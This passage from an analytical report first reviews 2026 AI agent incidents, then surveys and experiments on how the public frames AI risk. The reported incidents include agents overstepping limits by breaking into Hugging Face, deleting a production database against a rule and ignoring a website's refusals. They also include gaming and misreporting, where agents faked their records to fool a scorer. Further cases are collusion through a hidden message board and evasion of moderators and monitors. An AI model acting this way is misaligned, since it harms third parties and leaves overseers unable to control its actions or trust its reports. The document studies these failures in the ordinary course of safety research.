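The agents often recognised that they had gone beyond their task. One described the attack in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized" and continued. Another paused because it thought it should not harm real systems, then resumed when a different agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline, which it took as authorisation. Some refused to take part, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical". But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

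The apprentice story fits this case poorly. The broom does what the apprentice told it to do, but these agents disobeyed a clear instruction in order to get the score that was supposed to reward obeying it.

The rebellion story fits the agents' organisation better. Like Čapek's robots, they formed a group, gave one another orders and wrote about a "collective". But they wanted to pass a test, not to be free, and some gave up their own chances of passing to help the others. Agents that had seen the hidden code believed the scoring program would disqualify them, and called themselves "poisoned". Other agents recruited them for experiments that might end their runs. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) quotes one "poisoned" agent as concluding, "Sacrifice rational."

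These sacrifices are also hard to explain as agents pursuing their assigned tasks, since a disqualified agent had nothing left to win. OpenAI found that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and login details for the group. These are instrumental goals, but the agents pursued them for a group that no human had set up. OpenAI thinks the habit of communicating came from training in which agents work as a team.

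At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% managed to fake part of it, though only in small trials. The agents' stated purpose was to fool the scoring program. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. In a typical example of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious code change and gave it a misleading description.

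An investigator writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence called the incident "a major warning shot". A commenter suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that communicating and hiding information helped it do so. The two views are compatible, because an attack on another company can be a warning even if the system's only aim was to pass a test.

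OpenAI names four causes: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals. Complex cheating and forbidden communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and training had reinforced the cheating. The company now plans to reward models for recognising a broken task and stopping, and to train them to distrust instructions from agents with no authority to instruct them. It also found that running the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce its tendency to break into systems during this test more than 100-fold.

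### How well the stories fit

In all four incidents, the agents started from a task people had given them. In three, they also went against an explicit instruction or refusal, which doesn't fit the apprentice story.

| Incident | Did it push its task too far? | Did it ignore a known limit? | Did it deceive anyone? | Did it have an aim beyond the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database | Yes, to get past a login problem | Yes, a written rule | No sign of it | No sign of it |
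| Gym waiting list | Yes | No explicit rule reported | No, it told the user | No sign of it |
| Medicare portal | Yes | Yes, the website's refusals | None reported | None reported |
| Hugging Face | Yes | Yes, clear instructions | Yes, mostly aimed at the scoring program | Partly, in helping other agents |

Neither story would fit an agent that finished its task by a forbidden route and then falsely denied it. The broom doesn't lie, and a rebel lies to protect a plan, but this agent had no aim beyond finishing its task. It might lie because training had rewarded it for appearing to do good work, like the genie that learns to make people believe their wish came true. Or it might make the false statement by mistake, because it had lost track of its own actions. OpenAI has found a similar problem in its models, which were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks. The first explanation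 calls for different rewards and the second for better memory, but in either case people should check the logs before they believe the agent.

Part of the slow-decline story appears in the Hugging Face inquiry, though the story doesn't describe any of the four incidents themselves. Christiano expected people to hand the work of correcting AI systems over to AI once it became too complicated for them. METR did this in its inquiry. It had only six days at OpenAI's offices and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so it gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had run about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it, but the inquiry would have been impossible in that time without AI.

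### Genies, mops and rogues

Schneier and Raghavan begin their essay on modern genies with the database, Hugging Face and gym incidents. They write that in each, "the AI completed the task it was given", against the intentions of the people in charge. They define a genie as a creature that grants a wish exactly as worded.

The details don't support this. The PocketOS agent destroyed live data while trying to fix a test copy, most of the agents that began cheating on ExploitGym had impossible tasks, and Andrew reached third place instead of first. The instructions at PocketOS and in the ExploitGym test also prohibited what the agents did. Schneier and Raghavan are more convincing when they argue that the main change with AI is how quickly it grants a wish and how few people have to agree first. Andrew's agent didn't need consent from the gym or the stranger. The remedy Schneier and Raghavan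 propose, a "genie coefficient", would let a company compare agents before giving one access to its database. It would be most useful if it also counted how often agents break explicit rules.

In the South African Sunday Times' *The AI Pandora's Box is open*, a columnist remembers being frightened as a child by Mickey Mouse's multiplying mops and feels the same about OpenAI's "swarm". The columnist also compares the agents to toddlers escaping from a sandpit, street gangs, a genie and HAL. These comparisons suggest incompatible remedies. A counter-spell would stop the mops and the police could deal with gangs, but nobody can do much once Pandora's box is open. The columnist proposes no remedy and ends by asking whether humanity is doomed.

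Many headline writers preferred the metaphor of rebellion. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* both applied the word "rogue" to the agent in the PocketOS incident. ITPro wrote of "rogue AI agents" in its Medicare report, and SBS's *'Literally terrifying'* called the Hugging Face incident a "rogue" experiment. Information Age adapted HAL's best-known line for a heading about the gym: "Sorry Andrew, I'm afraid I can't do that". The reports used "rogue" for both a nine-second mistake and an attack that hundreds of agents carried on for days.

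Two members of the US Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, cited the Hugging Face incident when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Among other things, the bill would require large developers to be able to throttle their systems. But OpenAI could already stop its agents and began to do so once it noticed them. Like the owner of Wiener's bottle factory, it had a working switch and didn't know that it was time to use it. OpenAI later calculated that its monitoring system, which was not running on these tests, would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, which was too fast for anyone to reach a switch, and a confirmation step beforehand would have been more useful.

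De Backer (2026), in *When the flooding cannot be stopped*, shifts the blame from the brooms to the apprentice. De Backer was writing about AI companies after Coxon's resignation, not about one incident. In this version the companies remember the word that stops the brooms, but they would lose the most by saying it, and none of the proposals De Backer had read gave anyone else the power to say no. This suggests that an outside authority should be able to order a halt. De Backer also complains that Disney made the flood harmless, since the sorcerer clears it away in a moment and the audience goes home wanting the hat. The PocketOS incident ended similarly when Railway recovered the data.

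OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident partly supports De Backer. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The people who handled a related server failure in July did not understand what this behavior meant, and the tests resumed. Afterwards, however, OpenAI paused some of its training, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. A company can therefore halt its own work at its own expense, though OpenAI did so only after its agents had broken into another company.

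### Gaps in the evidence

Developers decide much of what outsiders learn. OpenAI chose the dates that METR could study and could remove non-public information from the report. METR believes the removals hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it says otherwise. It also admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting decisions, though not its main findings.

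Fortune (2026) reports that AI agents used a German wiki as a message board, an episode that OpenAI apparently did not disclose. When the site's moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and researchers who investigated inferred that employees had shut the agents down. If they are right, some agents were evading people and not just a scoring program, which makes the Hugging Face findings on deception less reassuring.

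Nobody knows how many agents do similar work without incident, and for coding and booking agents there isn't even a rough total of how many are running. For ExploitGym, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them, or at most 6%, used the message board. The rest may never have come across it, so they can't all be counted as agents that behaved well. These incidents show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Laboratory tests give rates, but only for the situations that researchers set up.

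The agents' motives are the hardest part to establish. Their written reasoning is the best evidence available, but METR used Sol to read most of it, and Sol tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. Sol's summary of the malicious code change with the misleading description did not make clear that the agent had been deceptive. When asked to check the summary, a second Sol agent replied that the first may have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

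## What the public says in surveys and message tests

Headlines that called AI agents "rogue" in 2026 show little about how readers picture AI. One way to find out is to ask people for a metaphor without suggesting any.

### Metaphors people choose for themselves

*From tools to thieves* reports a survey of about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants answered the question "What is the best metaphor for how AI works?" by completing a sentence beginning "AI is like" in their own words. The survey blocked copying and pasting, and the researchers removed 276 answers that closely resembled ChatGPT's, which left 11,790.

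Software then sorted the answers by meaning into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 groups. About 10% of the answers fitted none of these groups. Answers in the largest groups compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). None of the 20 groups is about rebellion or disobedience. Threatening machines do appear in the answers, but in the same groups as harmless ones.

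| Group | Share of answers | A harmless example | A threatening example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 8% | The robots that fill Amazon orders | The Terminator |
| Future shaper | 5% | Edison's light bulb | A runaway train that nobody can stop |
| Genie | 4% | Magic that does a job quickly | A genie that obeys whatever the consequences |
| Animal | 2% | A dog learning tricks | A tame wolf that could be dangerous |
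| God | 1% | A being that knows everything | The biggest threat to human existence after nuclear weapons |
| Folklore | 1% | A fairy godmother | A golem that turns on its maker |

All three familiar stories appear in these answers. The obedient genie fits the story of the sorcerer's apprentice. Another answer in the genie group describes a slow decline, in which AI comes to control everything from "behind the scenes" while people blame one another. The participant who chose the golem combined two of the stories by describing a golem that has no will of its own but will "inevitably turn on" its creator.

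The data don't show how common comparisons with rebels are. The six groups in the table make up about 20% of all answers, but many of the published examples are harmless, and other groups may also contain threats. The folklore group has only 78 answers, and these include fairy godmothers. Just 57 comparisons with a thief were enough to form a group, so rebellion is unlikely to have been a common theme, though rebels may be scattered among the robots, gods and golems.

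The question also asked how AI works, not what could go wrong with it, so someone who expects a robot revolt could still sensibly answer "a search engine". The researchers call the sample nationally representative, but in most months fewer than 3% of participants were 65 or older, compared with more than a fifth of American adults.

Over the period, the metaphors became more human-like. A language model classified each answer by whether "he" or "she" would fit it better than "it", and the share of human-like answers rose by 34%. More people compared AI to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and fewer compared it to a computer or a search engine. Comparisons to robots also became more common, but comparisons to genies and folklore characters showed no clear trend.

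The researchers also scored each answer for warmth by comparing it with lists of warm and cold words. Average warmth rose by 41%, while a similar score for competence fell by 8%. But the warmth score is crude. "Shoddy thief" and "It grinds my gears" scored as warm, and a "forever friend" who can't get up and leave scored as cold.

People who compared AI to a thief trusted it less than others did, and people who compared it to a god or a brain trusted it more. Participants' demographics, their use of AI and the date of the survey together explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphor groups raised this to 15%, and adding the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%. A person who already distrusts AI may look for an unflattering comparison, so these results don't show that a metaphor changes anyone's trust. Participants gave their metaphor before answering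 the questions about trust, which may have influenced those answers.

### Newspapers, Twitter and people who work in AI

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) looked for recurring ways of presenting AI in 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. Their software identified words that appear in similar contexts and grouped them into topics, which the researchers then named.

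One Twitter topic, "Sci-fi Movies", has "terminator" and "robocop" among its closest words. Another, "Existential Risk", has "take over", "wipe out" and "singularity". The method groups words that appear in similar sentences, as film titles do, so the separate topics don't show that Twitter users kept films and extinction apart. The topic "Killer Robots" shows how simple word counts can mislead. Its closest words include "putin" and "pentagon", which suggests that people were discussing weapons that armies might use, not machines that rebel against armies.

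The Twitter posts end in April 2023 and the articles in June 2024, so neither set covers the incidents of 2026. A list of the topics people discuss also doesn't show what they believe, since people who joke about the Terminator and people who fear it both mention it.

Anthis and colleagues also conducted 57 interviews with people who work in AI, in 2021 and 2023. These people are not typical of the public, but their answers show how a story can affect a decision. One participant, Paul, who had served on the AI ethics committee of a large international organisation, argued that AI can't be an agent of evil "when it's just doing as it was told", and that the bad guy is whoever gave the order. In the apprentice story, too, the blame falls on the person who gave the order. Paul thought the committee could still have agreed on some basic standards, but other members were frustrated that they couldn't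 treat AI as a moral agent, and the committee broke up without adopting any.

Another participant, Raymond, came closer to Čapek. Raymond mocked the plan to invent something more powerful than people and then enslave it, and asked how well slavery had worked out in the past. But Raymond also wanted AI to be clever enough to disobey, because a machine that does whatever it is told would help an evil and creative user cause enormous damage. Neither the rebellion story nor the apprentice story allows for disobedience as a safeguard.

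A participant called Charles hoped for a future like *Star Trek*, where Captain Kirk gives the computer orders. He feared one like *WALL-E*, a film about slow decline, though he described its people as slaves to technology. Another participant, Sergio, said that words such as "catastrophic" made him "switch off completely".

Anthis and colleagues suggest that a warning may also lose its call for regulation as it spreads. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" can become "superintelligence is coming", which may excite investors. They cite Sam Altman's remark that Yudkowsky, who wants to stop such systems, was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. A message could plausibly backfire this way, but the study did not measure how often that happens.

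### Worry and priority

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The same month, Public First asked 2,064 adults for Politico how great they thought the risk was. According to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), 17% said AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Republicans and Democrats were equally likely to say that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity.

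Other questions produced lower figures. When YouGov asked in 2026 about "a technology", rather than AI, causing the end of the human race, 41% were concerned, while 84% were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI (Jain 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

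| Poll | When | What people were asked about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | Published 30 September 2026 | AI as a potential threat to human survival | 73% concerned |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | The risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% said moderate, significant or almost certain |
| YouGov | 2026 | A technology causing the end of the human race | 41% concerned |
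| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | Whether AI is likely to cause human extinction | 27% said likely |
| The Argument | 29 May–3 June 2026 | The voter's two most important issues | 6% included AI |

These answers are compatible, because someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could reasonably be very concerned about it, just as people insure their houses against fire without thinking a fire is likely. The polls were also taken at different times, so the gap between 27% and 73% can't be attributed to wording alone. The Argument's poll came before the Hugging Face break-in, while Public First asked its questions just as former and current Anthropic employees were in the news for saying that AI could kill everyone.

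The last row of the table is about how voters rank AI as a political issue. According to Jain, exactly a quarter of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That leaves about 2% who thought extinction likely and included AI. They make up roughly 7% of those who thought extinction likely, while 6% of all voters included AI. Rounding makes the 7% uncertain, but voters who expected extinction seem to have been hardly any more likely than voters overall to rank AI as a top issue.

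A voter who can't pay the rent and can name only two issues may leave out AI. The result still shows why agreement with a strong statement is a poor measure of priority. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a July 2023 poll in which 70% of voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Voters could agree with that statement without leaving out another issue, as they must when they name AI as a top issue. Agreement also varies between groups. Only about 40% of the Harvard undergraduates who answered the same question in 2024 agreed.

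The pattern also appears in Europe. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Participants ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Yet 57% were worried about AI's effect on jobs, and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that people see AI as part of other problems they already care about. They also argue that legislation depends more on how high a priority voters give an issue than on how much they worry about it, because lobbyists have more influence over issues that voters don't follow.

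People can want governments to act on AI without considering it a top priority. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing AI development and 31% favoured continuing.

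CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac University, drew the same conclusion from the university's poll. None of the three stories fits this fear of misuse well, because it involves a person doing harm with a machine that obeys. The closest match is the governments in *R.U.R.* that buy robots as soldiers.

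### Which message people pick

Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages about AI risk on 1,063 American adults in October 2025 to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

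Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Existential risk came last overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, although 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, is good at ranking messages because it makes people choose between them. People who rate messages one at a time often give them all high marks. However, the method can't show whether any message changed anyone's mind.

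Suppose that 10% of people in each of two towns would sign a petition about AI before reading any messages. In the first town, a message about jobs raises this to 40% and one about extinction raises it to 35%. In the second, the jobs message raises it to 11% and the extinction message has no effect. A test that asks people to pick the most and least compelling messages might still give the same result in both towns, with jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least, even though both messages work well in the first town and neither does much in the second.

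Some messages must score below zero even if all 18 are persuasive, because every question produces one winner and one loser. If a win counts as +1 and a loss as −1, the scores of all the messages add up to zero. To measure whether a message changes minds, researchers would need to compare people who read it with similar people who didn't.

Three messages are also a small sample for a whole theme. Mental health scored badly mainly because of one message, in which a user says AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Without that message, the theme's average would have been about zero. A badly written message could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way, but that theme ranked low in nearly every group, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation.

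The most compelling theme may not be the best at getting people to act. Focus group participants cared a great deal about their jobs, but they rarely connected the danger to those jobs with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three reasons why talk of extinction fails. Reminders of death make people defensive, few people have an intuitive grasp of exponential growth, and nobody has personal experience of an AI takeover. They add that *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* give audiences something familiar to imagine but make the danger look like the work of a comic-book villain. These explanations come from research on other subjects, and Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experiments on AI. They also discuss a counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which raised concern about nuclear war even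 though nuclear war would kill almost everyone. They answer that many viewers had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk. The other two work for the communications agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want policies that would also prevent catastrophes, so they had no obvious reason to hope that messages about existential risk would do worse than the others. But they wrote the messages themselves, and the Seismic Foundation had already singled out jobs and relationships as promising themes in its five-country survey, so it would be useful to test messages written by another team.

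### A real incident in place of a warning

The research firm Engagious got a more encouraging result for people who want to talk about catastrophe. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, held in late July and in August 2026. In a dial test, participants listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about it.

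The first script began with present-day problems such as jobs and harm to children, then moved on to catastrophic risks. It argued that people should worry about such risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Most participants had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, risks that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed real.

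Participants in the second round also began to mention films and television without being asked for examples. They named *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *I, Robot*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *Mission: Impossible* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious suggests that the second script may have prompted these comparisons by acknowledging that AI risk sounds like "science fiction" and "Hollywood". The same script also introduced a real incident, so it is impossible to tell which of the two changes led people to mention films and television.

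The main finding has the same problem, because admitting that a danger sounds like a film might make a speaker more believable, whatever example follows. Engagious also replaced the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that it is dehumanizing, which scored much better. A third round with the break-in but no mention of Hollywood would have helped separate these effects. Engagious doesn't give the number of participants or their dial scores, so the size of the change is hard to judge.

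Engagious's wording may also have affected people's responses. Its summary says an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", hacked others and engaged in deception. All of that has some basis in what happened, but it makes the model sound like a rebellious prisoner. A summary that said the agents were trying to pass a test, and were mostly trying to fool the scoring program, might have reminded people of different films, or of school.

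The two message tests conflict less than they seem to. Trippenbach and colleagues found that existential risk did worse than jobs and children when tested directly against them. Engagious began with jobs and children and built up to catastrophe, so it never tested the themes against each other. Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people judge a danger by how easily they can think of an example. In October 2025, there was no well-known example of an AI catastrophe, but the break-in gave Engagious something close to one.

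The change may matter less for policy than it seems, because even in the first round participants supported all six proposed measures, including government testing and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation" in general, and some liberals doubted that governments would enforce the rules competently.

### Before and after a book talk

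Unlike the two message tests, a study by Kestin and Soares recorded what the same people believed before and after an event, held at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then raised counterarguments in a 35-minute conversation with him, and the audience asked questions afterwards.

In surveys before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". They were asked to assume that AI companies would carry on largely unimpeded, and they chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys.

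The median answer (the middle one when all the answers are put in order) rose from 50% to 70%, while the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most participants (61%) gave the same answer both times. Of the other 35, 29 raised their answer and 6 lowered it. The median moved so far because it can only take the midpoint of one of the ranges, so it jumps 20 points as soon as the middle person moves from 40–60% to 60–80%.

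People who attend a talk about a book with that title are unusual, as their starting estimate of 50% suggests. Before Soares spoke, 93% of them agreed that the risk should be a global priority, and afterwards 96% did. Forty people answered only the first survey. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the change among the rest would overstate the effect on the whole audience.

The study also had no control group. Some people might have changed their answers because they had spent an hour thinking about the question or felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous survey. Kestin and Soares could have estimated these effects by giving the same two surveys to similar people who heard a talk on something else. As the speaker and the moderator, they were also studying their own event.

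The groups started with similar estimates, but among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, 9 raised theirs and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 points. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and 2 lowered them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have got more out of the counterarguments, such as the point that language models may pick up human values from human writing. The experts may also have heard Soares's case before and already taken it into account. The newcomers also became more confident in their answers, but Kestin and Soares report no later survey, so the rise in the newcomers' estimates may not have lasted.

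## Randomised experiments on wording and framing

Kestin and Soares had no control group to compare with their audience. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, then compare their answers. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so if one group is more worried, the text is the likely reason. Psychologists have used this method to study metaphors for crime, and other researchers have since applied it to headlines about AI and terms for AI.

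### Crime as a beast or a virus

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half of them read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and the other half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime figures were the same in both versions. The students then wrote what Addison should do.

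Before the experiment, Thibodeau and Boroditsky had asked 28 other people how a city should deal with a real beast or a real virus. Those given the beast wanted to hunt it down and kill or cage it, while those given the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. The students' answers about crime leaned the same way. 74% of those who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed reforms such as reducing poverty or improving schools. When asked which part of the report had influenced them most, only 3% pointed to the metaphor, while most pointed to the crime figures.

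In a second experiment, changing a single word in the opening sentence ("beast" or "virus") produced a similar gap, 71% against 54%. The word had no such effect when participants only thought of a synonym for it before reading a report without the metaphor. The metaphor's position also seemed to matter. When it came in the first sentence, 40% of the beast group and 22% of the virus group chose to look into the police or prisons before making a recommendation, but the groups did not differ reliably when it came in the last sentence. Thibodeau and Boroditsky conclude that an early metaphor affects how people interpret what they read next. If the same is true of news about AI, "rogue" should have more influence in a headline than in the final paragraph.

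A second paper by the same researchers, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), found the effect even when participants chose from a list of policies and among people who couldn't remember the metaphor. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers repeated the test and added a version that said "Crime is a problem", because comparing a beast with a virus can't show which of the two changed people's minds. They also wrote versions without other phrases that might support either metaphor, such as the city's weakened "defense systems". In two of their four experiments, they asked participants about policies before and after they read the report.

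None of the four experiments showed an effect of the metaphor. In the two that asked for people's views both before and after they read the report, people moved towards enforcement whichever version they read, including the one without a metaphor. The first three experiments had about 250 participants each, so each had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect. Steen and colleagues calculated that they needed at least 967, so they ran the fourth with 1,026 and still found no effect.

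The dispute then centred on one of the listed policies, a proposal for neighbourhood watch programmes and more community outreach. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as Thibodeau and Boroditsky had done earlier. In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) reported that its average rating on a scale from 0 (pure reform) to 100 (pure enforcement) had fallen from 59 in 2011 to 37 in 2014. They therefore counted it as reform, reanalysed the answers of 350 people from the fourth experiment who had read the original beast or virus text, and found the expected effect, of about 5 percentage points.

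This change is reasonable because it follows people's own ratings of the policy. But Thibodeau and Boroditsky made it after another team had published a contradictory result, and with the old classification, the two teams' combined data pointed slightly in the opposite direction. The effect can't be very large if it depends on how researchers classify one policy.

To avoid the problem, Thibodeau and Boroditsky ran a new experiment with only two options, police patrols and education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the beast group and 53.4% of the virus group, a gap of 7.6 points, which is less than half the original 18. In 2011, they had described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference between Democrats and Republicans. In the new experiment, 71% of Republicans and 49% of Democrats chose patrols, a difference about three times as large as the metaphor's effect.

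Even the 7.6-point difference is uncertain. If the metaphor had no effect, two groups of about 260 people would still differ by at least that much about 8% of the time. Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported a more favourable figure of about 4% because they tested whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor, instead of comparing the two groups directly.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, also point to a small effect. Sopory and Dillard (2002), in *The Persuasive Effects of Metaphor*, compared metaphorical with literal messages and found an average correlation of 0.07 with attitude change. A later meta-analysis of studies from 2001 to 2015 found a correlation of 0.09, which is equivalent to a metaphor persuading 54.5% of its readers and a literal message persuading 45.5%. That difference could matter in a close vote, but most people would give the same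 answer either way. These averages compare metaphors with plain language, so they can't show whether one metaphor for AI works better than another.

### Headlines about extinction

Some critics argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

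Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines about existential risk from AI, each with a short introductory text. A second group read five about AI's present harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT rewrote real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across topics.

The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed people's ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and about three would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by chance even if all 69 were false.

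| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
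| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of present harms | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

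The headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 and 0.25 points on the five-point scale, about 7% and 6% of the 4 points between its lowest and highest answers. On the ten-point scale, the change was about 3% of the range and could easily be due to chance.

The question about capability was also ambiguous. It asked how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem, so people could give a higher answer because AI now seemed more powerful, without thinking a disaster had become more likely. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

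Only one result in the table supports the critics. In May, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed statistical significance. In the larger June experiment, their ratings were slightly higher. In February, headlines about existential risk had increased concern about what AI could do in the present, perhaps because frightening headlines make AI in general seem more dangerous. Participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

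This is good evidence against a strong distraction effect on what individuals think just after reading. It is weaker evidence about newspapers and parliaments, where attention to one kind of harm can leave less for the other. Participants can rate both kinds 9 out of 10, so their ratings don't capture that competition.

Participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' message test found existential risk the least compelling theme, but headlines about it modestly changed people's answers in Hoes and Gilardi's experiment. Hoes and Gilardi did not test different routes to catastrophe separately, so their results can't show whether a revolt, an accident or a slow decline would have worried people most.

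### Human words for machines

News reports can suggest the rebellion story without mentioning a film, by using words that imply a machine has intentions. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) argue that descriptions of AI influence how people understand it and which roles they let it have. They suggest that even ordinary grammar may contribute, as in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", where the verb makes the program sound like a person speaking.

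Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's opinions of it. Between January and May 2026, they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and gave each three articles to read, seven or eight pages in all. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading. The researchers excluded anyone who answered fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions correctly, which left 815 people.

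Two groups read about large language models and two about recommendation systems, the software that suggests films or products. For each subject, one group's version used anthropomorphic language, which gives a machine human traits, and the other's did not. One article, for example, said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", where the plain version had "the mechanisms behind them". The researchers also rewrote sentences to present AI as a tool that people use. They counted "AI is crafting content" as anthropomorphic, but not "AI is being used to produce content".

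A fifth, smaller group read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. Hou and colleagues included it to check that a single reading session could change views at all. They chose warnings because an earlier experiment by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, published in *Science Communication* in 2025, suggested that texts about risk can change readers' views.

The table shows the average change on three five-point measures. A positive number means more agreement that humans may lose control, a better opinion of AI's effect on society, or more confidence in safety testing.

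| Text | Readers | Humans may lose control | AI's effect on society | Confidence in safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
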